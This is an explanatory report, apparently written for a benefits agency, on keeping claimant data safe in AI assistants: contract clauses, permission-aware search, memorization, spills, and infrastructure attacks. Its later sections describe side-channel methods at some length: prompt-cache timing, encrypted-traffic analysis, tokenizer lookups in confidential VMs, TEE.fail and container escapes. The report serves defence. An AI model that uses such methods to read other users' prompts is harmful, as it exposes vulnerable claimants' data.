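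GSA issued the final text of that clause at the end of September 2026, after two rounds of public comment. It took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the published regulation before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

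GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model product and enters its data into it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. This closes a common gap, since a caseworker could otherwise accept terms her agency had refused. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, and subcontractors that handle government data take on the relevant duties too.

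*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) summarizes the detailed data rules in GSA's June draft. The draft prohibited contractors from using government data to train or improve a model, selling the data, or keeping it beyond the contract's terms. Contractors would have had to separate it logically from other customers' data, hold it only at agreed locations, and certify in writing that they had deleted it when the contract ended. The draft also called for "eyes off" handling, in which software processes the data and technical controls prevent the contractor's staff from seeing it.

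Strict "eyes off" handling is hard to reconcile with the review that Anthropic requires for its Fable models. The final clause lets hosting, security and support companies have access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A provider could argue that reviewing flagged prompts is necessary because the developer will not supply the model otherwise. An agency could reply that it is paying for answers about claims and that abuse review serves the developer. It would be much better to settle this before signing, because otherwise an AWS employee could read a claimant's medical letter before the parties agree on whether the contract allows it.

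*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calling the clause a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees improvements but still expects parts of the clause to discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the draft.

### Which governments can demand the data

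A government may still be able to obtain data stored in another country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French public data without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

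US cloud companies reply that such demands need valid legal process and that they can contest them in court. They now sell "sovereign" clouds with European staff and separate legal entities, but critics doubt that these arrangements help if an American parent company still has control. Customers can hold their own encryption keys, which protects stored files well but prompts less well, because the inference server normally needs readable text. Confidential computing can reduce that exposure.

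The US also worries that foreign governments could obtain its data. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those developed and produced in the United States and, according to Letson and colleagues, banned all others, including foreign components. The June version instead based the test on who controlled the model and whether a foreign government could compel disclosure of the data. This is a better test because a harmless open-source library from abroad does not give a foreign court power over claim files.

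Will reports that the final clause does not require prime contractors to pass down the foreign-control requirements for open-source components or for models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception does not cover models with only published weights. If the agency runs such a model on its own machines, the developer never receives the prompts, so the risk of compelled disclosure is a weak reason for excluding these models. A stronger reason is that outsiders cannot inspect the training data for tampering.

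### Two caseworkers and one search index

Most of the people who could misuse a claimant's data already work at the agency. The claims database can check each caseworker's token, as the design in the previous section requires, but a search index holds a second copy of the documents. Unless the index also enforces permissions, it will return the closest match to any user who searches it, whether or not they are allowed to see that document.

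Suppose Dana handles ordinary claims and Luis handles claims from people whose addresses the agency keeps secret for their safety. Dana asks the assistant about earlier claims at 12 Mill Lane. The search scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's, and the application passes the three highest-scoring passages to the model.

| Passage | Score | Dana may read | Luis may read |
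| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim 5120, new address after leaving Mill Lane | 0.91 | No | Yes |
| Claim 5120, support worker's letter | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Claim 4417, tenancy at Mill Lane | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Policy manual, several claims at one address | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |
| Claim 3306, earlier tenancy at Mill Lane | 0.77 | Yes | No |

With no filter, the model reads both passages from claim 5120 and may reveal the secret address to Dana. Once the model has read a passage, the agency can't be sure of keeping it out of the answer. The developer could instruct the model to withhold the address, but Dana could rephrase her question, and the answer might still mention that a former tenant left for safety reasons. A filter on the finished answer would have to recognize every paraphrase.

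The application could instead remove forbidden passages after the search, before they reach the model. This protects claim 5120, but Dana then gets only one passage, although the index holds two more that would help her. She might also infer from the gap that something is hidden. Applying her permissions inside the search is better, because the search then ranks only passages she may read. She gets passages from claim 4417, the manual and claim 3306. When Luis asks the same question, he gets both passages from claim 5120 and the one from claim 4417.

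Document permissions also have to be current. Many search indexes copy permissions when they copy the document, so an employee who changes teams may keep their old access until the next update. The application can prevent this by rechecking permissions in the source system before it passes anything to the model. Saved answers and agent memory need the same check, because a summary is as sensitive as the documents behind it.

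Controls that rely on existing file permissions don't protect data if those permissions are wrong. Many organizations have files that every employee can open but nobody finds. An AI assistant can find them easily, so an agency should fix the permissions on its shared folders before connecting them to the assistant.

### Harmless facts that add up

Information can leak even when the permissions on every document are correct. Suppose the staff directory shows that a support worker is based at a women's refuge, a shared calendar shows her weekly meetings with a claimant, and a travel refund shows which bus the claimant takes home. A user who is allowed to see all three records can work out roughly where the claimant is hiding.

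Aggregation, which means combining pieces of information to reveal something that none of them reveals alone, predates AI. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later recalculated the figure as 63%. US classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something new. An AI assistant makes aggregation easier because a user no longer needs to know which records to compare and can just ask where a claimant might be living.

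A document filter cannot stop this because every document passes it. The agency can restrict each search to the claim the caseworker is working on, which blocks many combinations but makes the search somewhat less useful. It can also keep the most revealing sources, such as calendars, out of the index. The agency may be able to learn from logs who has been asking about people outside their caseload, but only afterwards.

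The GSA clause extends the idea to records of how the government uses a model. Its definition of "government usage context" resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, proposed in July. According to Will, she asked whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record shows it. A vendor that stores no prompts might still see that a fraud team had begun sending thousands of requests late at night, which could reveal an investigation.

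### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Answering a prompt does not change a model's weights, so they do not retain data from the prompt. The agency might consider fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples, to teach the assistant its style of letter. This changes the weights, and the model can then memorize some of the examples and repeat them word for word.

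Researchers commonly test whether a model has memorized a training passage by giving it the first 50 tokens and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorize more, and that models memorize more of the passages that occur often in the training data. Models also reproduce more memorized text when given longer prompts.

A single attempt can understate the risk because a model's output is usually partly random. The formula for repeated prompt injections applies here too, and its assumption that attempts are independent holds if the attacker resends the same prompt in a fresh session each time. A passage that the model produces 1% of the time will therefore probably appear at least once in 100 attempts.

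Memorization can be extensive. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce short excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. A famous book probably occurs many times in the training data, so this result is weak evidence about a letter that occurs once. But claim files contain many repeated forms and quoted emails, and fine-tuning often runs over the same examples several times.

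Removing duplicates from training data is the easiest defence. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often, with equal or better accuracy. Deduplication does not protect a passage that occurs only once.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible resulting models,

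Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record can barely change which model training produces, so the model can reveal little about that record. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In practice, the training software limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise.

The noise reduces accuracy. Da Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it scored 90.2% without the noise and 87.8% with ε = 6.7. The loss is small, but the formal guarantee is weak because e^6.7 is about 800. Real attacks generally achieve much less than the formula allows. Training a whole model this way lowers performance more. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with ε of at most 2, showed no detectable memorization but performed about as well as ordinary models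 from five years earlier.

An agency would also have to decide what counts as one record. If a claimant has 40 letters and the guarantee covers one letter, the ε for the claimant can be up to 40 times as large. All of a claimant's letters should therefore count as one record, which requires more noise.

Even perfect training would not solve the problem of Dana and Luis. Model weights don't carry access permissions for individual documents, so anyone who can query a fine-tuned model can try to extract anything it learned. The benefits agency would do better to fine-tune on its policy manual and invented letters, and to keep real claim files in a store that checks who is requesting them.

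### When data enters the wrong system

A spill occurs when data enters a system not authorized to hold it. An official might paste a Secret memo into an assistant approved only for IL5, or the assistant might retrieve a misfiled one. The SP 800-53 control for spills, IR-9, calls for the organization to identify the information, alert the right people, isolate the affected system, remove the data and find any other systems it reached.

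The last step is the hardest with a language model service because one prompt can create many copies. Deleting a log entry may leave copies in exports and backups, which the agency then has to purge or lock away until they expire. The agency has no control over the provider's abuse-monitoring store. If the memo entered a service that keeps flagged text for 30 days, a reviewer without a security clearance might read it before anyone reported the spill. This is one of the best arguments for zero retention, which leaves the provider with no stored prompts to purge.

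Deleting the original document does not remove its passages or embeddings from a search index, and some databases only mark an entry as deleted until they next rebuild the index. John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a program could recover 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. The agency should therefore treat embeddings as copies of the text, delete them along with the passages, and rebuild the index.

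The memo is hardest to remove if someone fine-tuned a model on it, because nobody can find it in the weights and erase it. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" chosen material, but Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that compressing a model treated this way to save memory could bring most of the material back. The dependable remedy is to discard the fine-tuned weights and retrain from a version that predates the spill. This is much easier if the agency has kept the original model and a list of what went into each training run.

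### Chatbots the agency never approved

All of these arrangements assume that staff use the approved assistant. In September 2024 the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, published an investigation into a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court. The worker had entered personal details about a child at risk. The generated text also played down the danger. It presented a doll that the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys.

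The commissioner found that nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13% of its staff, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Not all of them will have entered case details, but the department had no reliable way to tell who had. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools.

In March 2025, a contractor for New South Wales's reconstruction authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It held information on up to 3,000 people who had applied for help after floods. The public learned of the upload that October.

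Blocking works on the agency's own network and laptops, but not on personal phones. Training helps a little. The people in these cases seem to have been trying to finish ordinary work faster, so an approved assistant that does the same job is probably the most effective control, provided it is available before staff get used to something else.

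## How well does the infrastructure keep prompts away from other tenants and the cloud operator?

Even if nobody keeps a copy of the caseworker's prompt, it has to pass through machines that the benefits agency doesn't own. The neighbouring tenant and the cloud operator, two of the attackers from the first section, could try to read it there.

### Layers of separation

Cloud providers put several barriers between customers, and each one stops different people.

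| Layer | What it does | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate region and staff | Keeps government customers on their own sites, often with vetted administrators | Commercial tenants and most of the provider's workforce | Other tenants in the region and its own administrators |
| Private network endpoint | Gives the model service an address inside the agency's network and can refuse calls from anywhere else | A thief who uses a stolen key from the internet | Anyone already on the agency's network |
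| Dedicated host | Reserves a physical machine for one tenant | A neighbouring tenant looking for leaks in shared hardware | The operator |
| Virtual machine | Gives each tenant its own operating system | A neighbouring tenant, barring a flaw in the software that divides the machine | The operator, who controls that software |
| Partitioned GPU | Divides one GPU's memory and processors into fixed parts | A neighbouring tenant trying to read GPU memory | The operator |
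| Disconnected network | Removes the route to the internet | Remote intruders, and a supplier's tampered software trying to send data out | The agency's own administrators |

None of these layers stops a forged letter or a curious caseworker, because both arrive through the front door.

Some ways of sharing a GPU are much safer than others. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one processor into as many as seven fixed partitions, each with its own memory. Time-slicing is cheaper, but programs take turns on the whole GPU without that memory barrier. For claim files, the agency should insist on fixed partitions or an unshared GPU.

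LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small working memory between programs. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user of the same machine. Nvidia's GPUs, the most common in data centres, were not affected. The flaw is mostly no longer a concern, but an agency with older AMD hardware should still check that it has the fix.

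Virtual machines and GPU partitions also help less than the table suggests when the agency rents a hosted model. The provider may run many tenants' requests at once on the same inference server and GPU, with only the server's bookkeeping to keep them apart. Such bookkeeping can fail. In March 2023, a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Information can also leak between tenants when the bookkeeping works correctly.

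### What a fast reply gives away

As a model reads a prompt, it calculates values for each token that it will need when processing later tokens. Inference servers keep these values in memory, in a store called the KV cache. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored values and starts answering sooner. This saves the benefits agency money because its assistant sends the same system prompt and tool descriptions with every request. But if several tenants share a cache, a tenant can tell from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text.

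*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so no stranger could have sent the same one by chance.

1. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt between one and 25 times.
2. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured the time until the first token came back.
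3. The second account also timed completely new prompts.
4. After 250 timings of each kind, the researchers checked whether the repeated openings got faster replies. They counted a difference only if the odds of seeing it without caching were below one in 100 million.

Tests for prompt caching first used one user as both victim and attacker, then two users in the same organization, and finally two users from different organizations. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model.

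The seven providers with shared caches included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, but in both cases the cache belonged to an embedding model, which indexes documents for search. The researchers detected no caching in the chat models they tested on Azure and Amazon Bedrock. At least five providers made changes after hearing the results.

This kind of attack confirms a guess, but recovering an unknown prompt with it is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried to rebuild prompts one token at a time and failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token, and each guess they sent entered the cache and spoiled the next measurement. The match also has to start at the first token, so an outsider would need to know the agency's exact system prompt and everything else that comes before the secret. The researchers warn that known templates with blanks for personal details may be easier targets.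 Benefits agencies handle many such forms.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now limit each cache to one account, workspace or organization. It also shows that keeping a shared cache and delaying the fast replies, as some researchers prefer, doesn't hide cache hits from an attacker. An inference server processes requests in steps, each with a fixed budget of tokens, and usually takes them in order of arrival. When one request hits the cache, the server skips some work, and every request waiting behind it finishes sooner. An attacker can therefore detect a hit without timing the reply to the test prompt, by sending short requests before and after it and counting how many steps those take.

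On one server running vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, at up to half its capacity, a single test almost always identified whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. However, for a text of 1,024 tokens at half capacity, the attacker has to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds, and the attack is harder against a service that spreads requests over many machines. Random delays are a poor defense because, to hide the signal on an idle server, they would have to average 9 to 16 times the time that the cache saved.

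The dependable fix is to give each group of users its own cache. In vLLM, the application can do this by attaching a value called a salt to each request. The server mixes the salt into the cache's index, so only requests with the same salt can match. An agency that runs its own server has to set this up itself. If Dana and Luis from the previous section shared a cache, Dana could test whether someone had recently sent a particular letter from a protected claim, provided she already knew its text. Giving each team its own salt would prevent that. An agency that buys through a reseller should also ask whether the reseller puts several customers under one account, which Sun and Xiao have seen happen.

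### The shape of encrypted traffic

TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections, hides the content of a message but not its length. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so someone watching the connection sees packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) built an attack that identifies the topic of a prompt from encrypted traffic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions, recorded the traffic and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic. They then tested the classifiers on wordings held back from training. On a scale where guessing scores about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for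 17 of the models.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a more realistic case, with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For the same number of models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is a large extrapolation, because they had fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations per model, hardly enough to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, if the observer found 20% of the targets, only about 17% of the alarms would be correct.

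OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October across the models it hosts on Azure. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random-length filler to each piece of the stream, one of three defences the researchers measured on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random filler | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
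| Five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These improvements are more important than they look from the scores. GPT-4o on Azure scored 90.1% without filler, and in the 10,000-to-one projection only about 1% of the alarms for that model would have been correct. GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for the other models tested.

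*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to agents. The attack identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of prompt the model had received. For teams of agents, it identified the type of task, such as contract analysis or bug fixing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew all the options in advance, and the prompt test used only 60 different prompts. But the tests used open-weight models on the researchers' own servers, and an agency that hosts models this way gets no filler from a vendor and has to add its own.

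For the benefits assistant, the easiest defence is to turn streaming off and send each answer in one piece. The caseworker waits a few seconds longer, and an observer sees only the total length and the delay, though even these can leak information. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that used the number of tokens in a translation to identify the target language. At this agency, the same method could reveal which language a claimant reads. Padding answers to a few standard lengths would hide most of this information.

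### Confidential computing, step by step

The inference server works on readable text, so an administrator with enough access to an ordinary virtual machine can copy a prompt from its memory. Computing on data while it stays encrypted is possible but too slow for a chatbot.

Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt data in memory and shield it from the machine's operator during processing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works for language models. If the benefits agency ran its own model on a rented GPU, it would work roughly like this.

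1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and encrypts its traffic with the main processor. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs.
3. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own. This is attestation.
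4. The agency's key server, which runs outside the provider's control, checks that both reports come from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match software the agency has approved.
5. If they match, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.
6. The application opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine, and only then sends the claimant's file.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the provider runs the key server too, the agency is back to trusting the operator.

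Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show how it behaves. If the approved inference server writes prompts to a log, confidential computing will not stop it, and encrypting memory does nothing to stop the forged letter. The technique also suits an agency that runs its own model better than one that rents a hosted model, because an agency can't recognize the fingerprint of software it has never seen. Providers could publish that software for inspection. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google are deploying confidential inference on a large scale.

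### Overheads and availability

Measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that throughput fell by 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger loss on Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

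| Study | GPU | Loss of throughput | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% | Smaller loss with larger batches and longer inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% for two models | First token arrived 21.8% and 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% if well configured | 30–40% if badly configured; 10–13% for training |

Wang and colleagues report their speed losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed, whereas the table uses the more usual method of dividing by the normal speed.

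Software settings probably explain part of the spread. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to the GPU. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as normal. Recording the whole sequence and sending it as one command cut the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low figure, but the mechanism they describe is plausible and easy to check. Until the agency runs its own test, it is safer to budget for the 15% to 25% of spare capacity that Wang and colleagues recommend.

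A small model can also run on a protected main processor with no GPU. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters took 11 seconds per request this way, against 0.4 seconds on a confidential GPU. Eleven seconds is too slow for a caseworker but acceptable for summarizing letters overnight.

Availability may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Microsoft and Google both offered confidential H100s in 2025, but in commercial regions, and Wang and colleagues tested a Google machine in one of those regions. Google sells much of its government service from its ordinary US regions under extra controls, so an agency might be able to use the same type of machine if the certification covers it. Amazon's GovCloud has Nitro Enclaves, which isolate a program from administrators but cannot use a GPU. Because a provider's government region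 may lack the confidential GPUs in its commercial catalogue, an agency should get the exact machine type and region confirmed in writing before designing a system around them.

### Attacks on the protected machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware behind confidential computing. They inserted a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots and recorded the encrypted data passing through. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000.

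The attack works because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically every time. An attacker who sees an encrypted pattern repeat can gradually work out what it stands for. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the same weakness and explains that a real fix requires changing the processor's encryption circuits.

The researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that describes an unprotected machine as protected. They showed that this also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection. At the benefits agency, the key server would accept the forged report as valid in step 4 and release the key to the weights.

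The manufacturers do not plan to fix this in current products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published the same day as the research, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation.

Their position is more reasonable for a guarded government data centre than for a server in an unguarded rented space. An administrator working remotely can't insert a device into a memory slot, and one on site would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues. Confidential computing therefore gives good protection against a single rogue administrator or an intruder using a stolen account, but much less against a provider that decides, or is forced, to open its own machines.

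However, guards at one site don't prevent forged reports, because an attacker could extract a key from a server elsewhere. The agency's key server should accept reports only from machines its provider owns. Intel says platform owners can use certificates, checked during attestation, to show which machines they control.

Another attack is more worrying in one respect, because it needs no physical access. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) recovered prompts from a confidential virtual machine using only software on the host, which the cloud operator controls.

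Lee and colleagues explain how a cloud operator can reconstruct prompts even when memory is encrypted. Before the GPU does any work, a tokenizer on the main processor converts the text to tokens. It starts with single characters and repeatedly looks up in a table which neighbouring pair to join. The table's contents stay encrypted, but the operator can observe which 64-byte block of memory each lookup touches. The operator can first send its own prompts to learn where each entry sits, then use the lookups from someone else's prompt to reconstruct it. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

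*TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel says software inside the protected machine can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels, while AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope. Ordinary inference software doesn't follow such guidance, and until recently doing so was too slow to be practical, because a standard method of hiding memory accesses made the tokenizer about 19 times slower. Lee and colleagues built a faster version that keeps several shuffled copies of the tokenizer's tables and reshuffles one while the others are in use. It matched the normal time to first token for prompts of realistic length, although the operator can still see how long each prompt is. An agency could also avoid most of the leak by converting text to tokens and back on its own premises.

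### Stealing the weights

An attacker who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere, without the owner's logging or usage limits. This hardly matters for an open-weight model. A closed model's weights are extremely valuable to rivals and foreign governments, but the developer and the cloud provider are responsible for guarding them. The benefits agency's main concern is a model it has fine-tuned on its own files. Such a model can memorize passages from those files, so a thief could keep prompting it until it produced parts of claimants' letters.

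Fine-tuned weights can also be easier to smuggle out. Many teams train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about 31 hours. Sending a 100-megabyte adapter would take 80 seconds, so a cap on outbound traffic that helps protect a large model does almost nothing to protect an adapter.

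A thief is most likely to get an adapter through a stolen storage password, a forgotten backup or an administrator's account with too much access. The agency should protect an adapter as strictly as the most sensitive file in its training data. It should encrypt the adapter with its own key and release that key only to an attested inference server, so that anyone who copies the stored file cannot read it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes a design that goes further, with a separate protected machine for each private adapter. Serving many adapters from one machine is cheaper, but each tenant then needs its own key and cache.

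Attackers can also learn about a model by querying it. Gu and colleagues worked out from caching alone that an OpenAI embedding model used a decoder-only design, which the company had not made public. They also cite earlier attacks that recovered the last layer of a model's weights through its public interface, but both findings fall far short of copying a whole model.

### Encryption in transit and the December 2026 warnings

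Every connection in the request path needs TLS, including those inside the data centre. A common weak point is the load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. It often decrypts traffic to route it, and if it then forwards the traffic unencrypted, anyone with access to the internal network can read the prompts. With confidential computing, traffic must stay encrypted through the load balancer and into the protected machine, or the operator can read prompts on the way in.

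In TLS, the client and server begin each connection by agreeing on a secret key, traditionally with mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. No such computer is known to exist, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built. This is a serious risk for a benefits agency, because a medical letter may stay sensitive for the rest of the claimant's life. Newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics designed to resist such a computer.

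The move to these standards became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their transition. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

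Officials did not identify the algorithms, and the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC kept its timetable, which says the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional". About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

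An agency that doesn't know which algorithms are affected can't patch selectively, so it needs a list of everywhere it uses public-key cryptography. The list should include attestation, because the signatures on current hardware reports mostly use older algorithms. The agency should first replace the cryptography on connections that carry claim files over public networks, because it can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

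The agency should also expect to change algorithms more than once. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the ability to swap algorithms as part of the migration. The agency should make the algorithm a setting in its application and ask its cloud provider to do the same before renewing the contract.

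## What does container hardening protect when a model is being served?

Container hardening limits what an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw in the inference server's software, an attack that encrypted memory and connections don't stop. The server usually runs in a container, so an attacker who takes it over starts out inside that container. Hardening leaves the attacker little to use there and few ways to reach the rest of the machine. An agency that runs its own model is responsible for this hardening, but one that uses a hosted model can only ask how the provider has done it.

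### How a container separates programs

A container is an ordinary program on the host machine that the Linux kernel restricts in three ways.

- Namespaces control what the program can see. It gets its own list of files, running programs and network connections, and its neighbours do not appear there.
- Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use.
- System-call filters limit what it can ask the kernel to do. A program makes a system call whenever it opens a file or sends data, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. The usual filter, seccomp, refuses calls that the operator has not allowed.

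All the containers on a host share one kernel, which enforces all three restrictions. A kernel flaw can therefore let a program in one container take over the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who controls that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine.

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026, was a severe example. It let an ordinary user with read-only access to a file change the copy that Linux keeps in memory. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw dated from 2017, and researchers found it with the help of AI. UCLA (2026) warned that a compromised container could escape to the host, and cited reports of attacks within a day of the disclosure.

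Many organizations manage their containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and stops them across a cluster of machines. Schneier notes in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* that neither the strictest of Kubernetes's standard security profiles nor its default system-call filter blocked the Copy.Fail attack. Tools that check files on disk for tampering also failed to detect it. Containers that followed the standard advice remained vulnerable until someone patched the host.

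A stricter system-call filter might have helped against Copy Fail, since an inference server has little reason to use the part of the kernel that contained the flaw. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) recommends a separate list of allowed system calls for each container, based on the application it runs. But writing such a list takes a lot of work, and a missing entry can crash the server.

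### Why GPUs weaken the isolation

An inference server needs direct access to the host's GPU. Its requests go to the GPU driver, a very large piece of software that runs partly inside the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can be as serious as one in Linux itself. The system-call filter gives little protection here because most requests to the driver go through one general-purpose call, and the filter cannot read most of what they contain.

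A container also can't attach a GPU to itself. On machines with Nvidia hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit attaches the GPU as the container starts, and part of the toolkit runs on the host with full privileges. The toolkit has to work with the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts, and an attacker may have written that image.

In 2025 the security company Wiz found that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit accepted certain settings from a container's image while running with elevated privileges on the host. A malicious image could use those settings to make the toolkit load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, a severity of 9.0 out of 10. On a service where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, one customer could have stolen or altered the data and models of all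 the others on the same machine. Wiz had already used similar flaws to reach customer data at two cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

Nvidia announced the flaw on 15 July 2025 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could switch off the faulty step. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a CISA assessment, made only three days after the announcement, that found no known exploitation.

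An earlier toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, also allowed a full takeover of the host. The security company ZeroPath describes it as a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Nvidia's first fix, in September 2024, was incomplete, and a second followed in early 2025.

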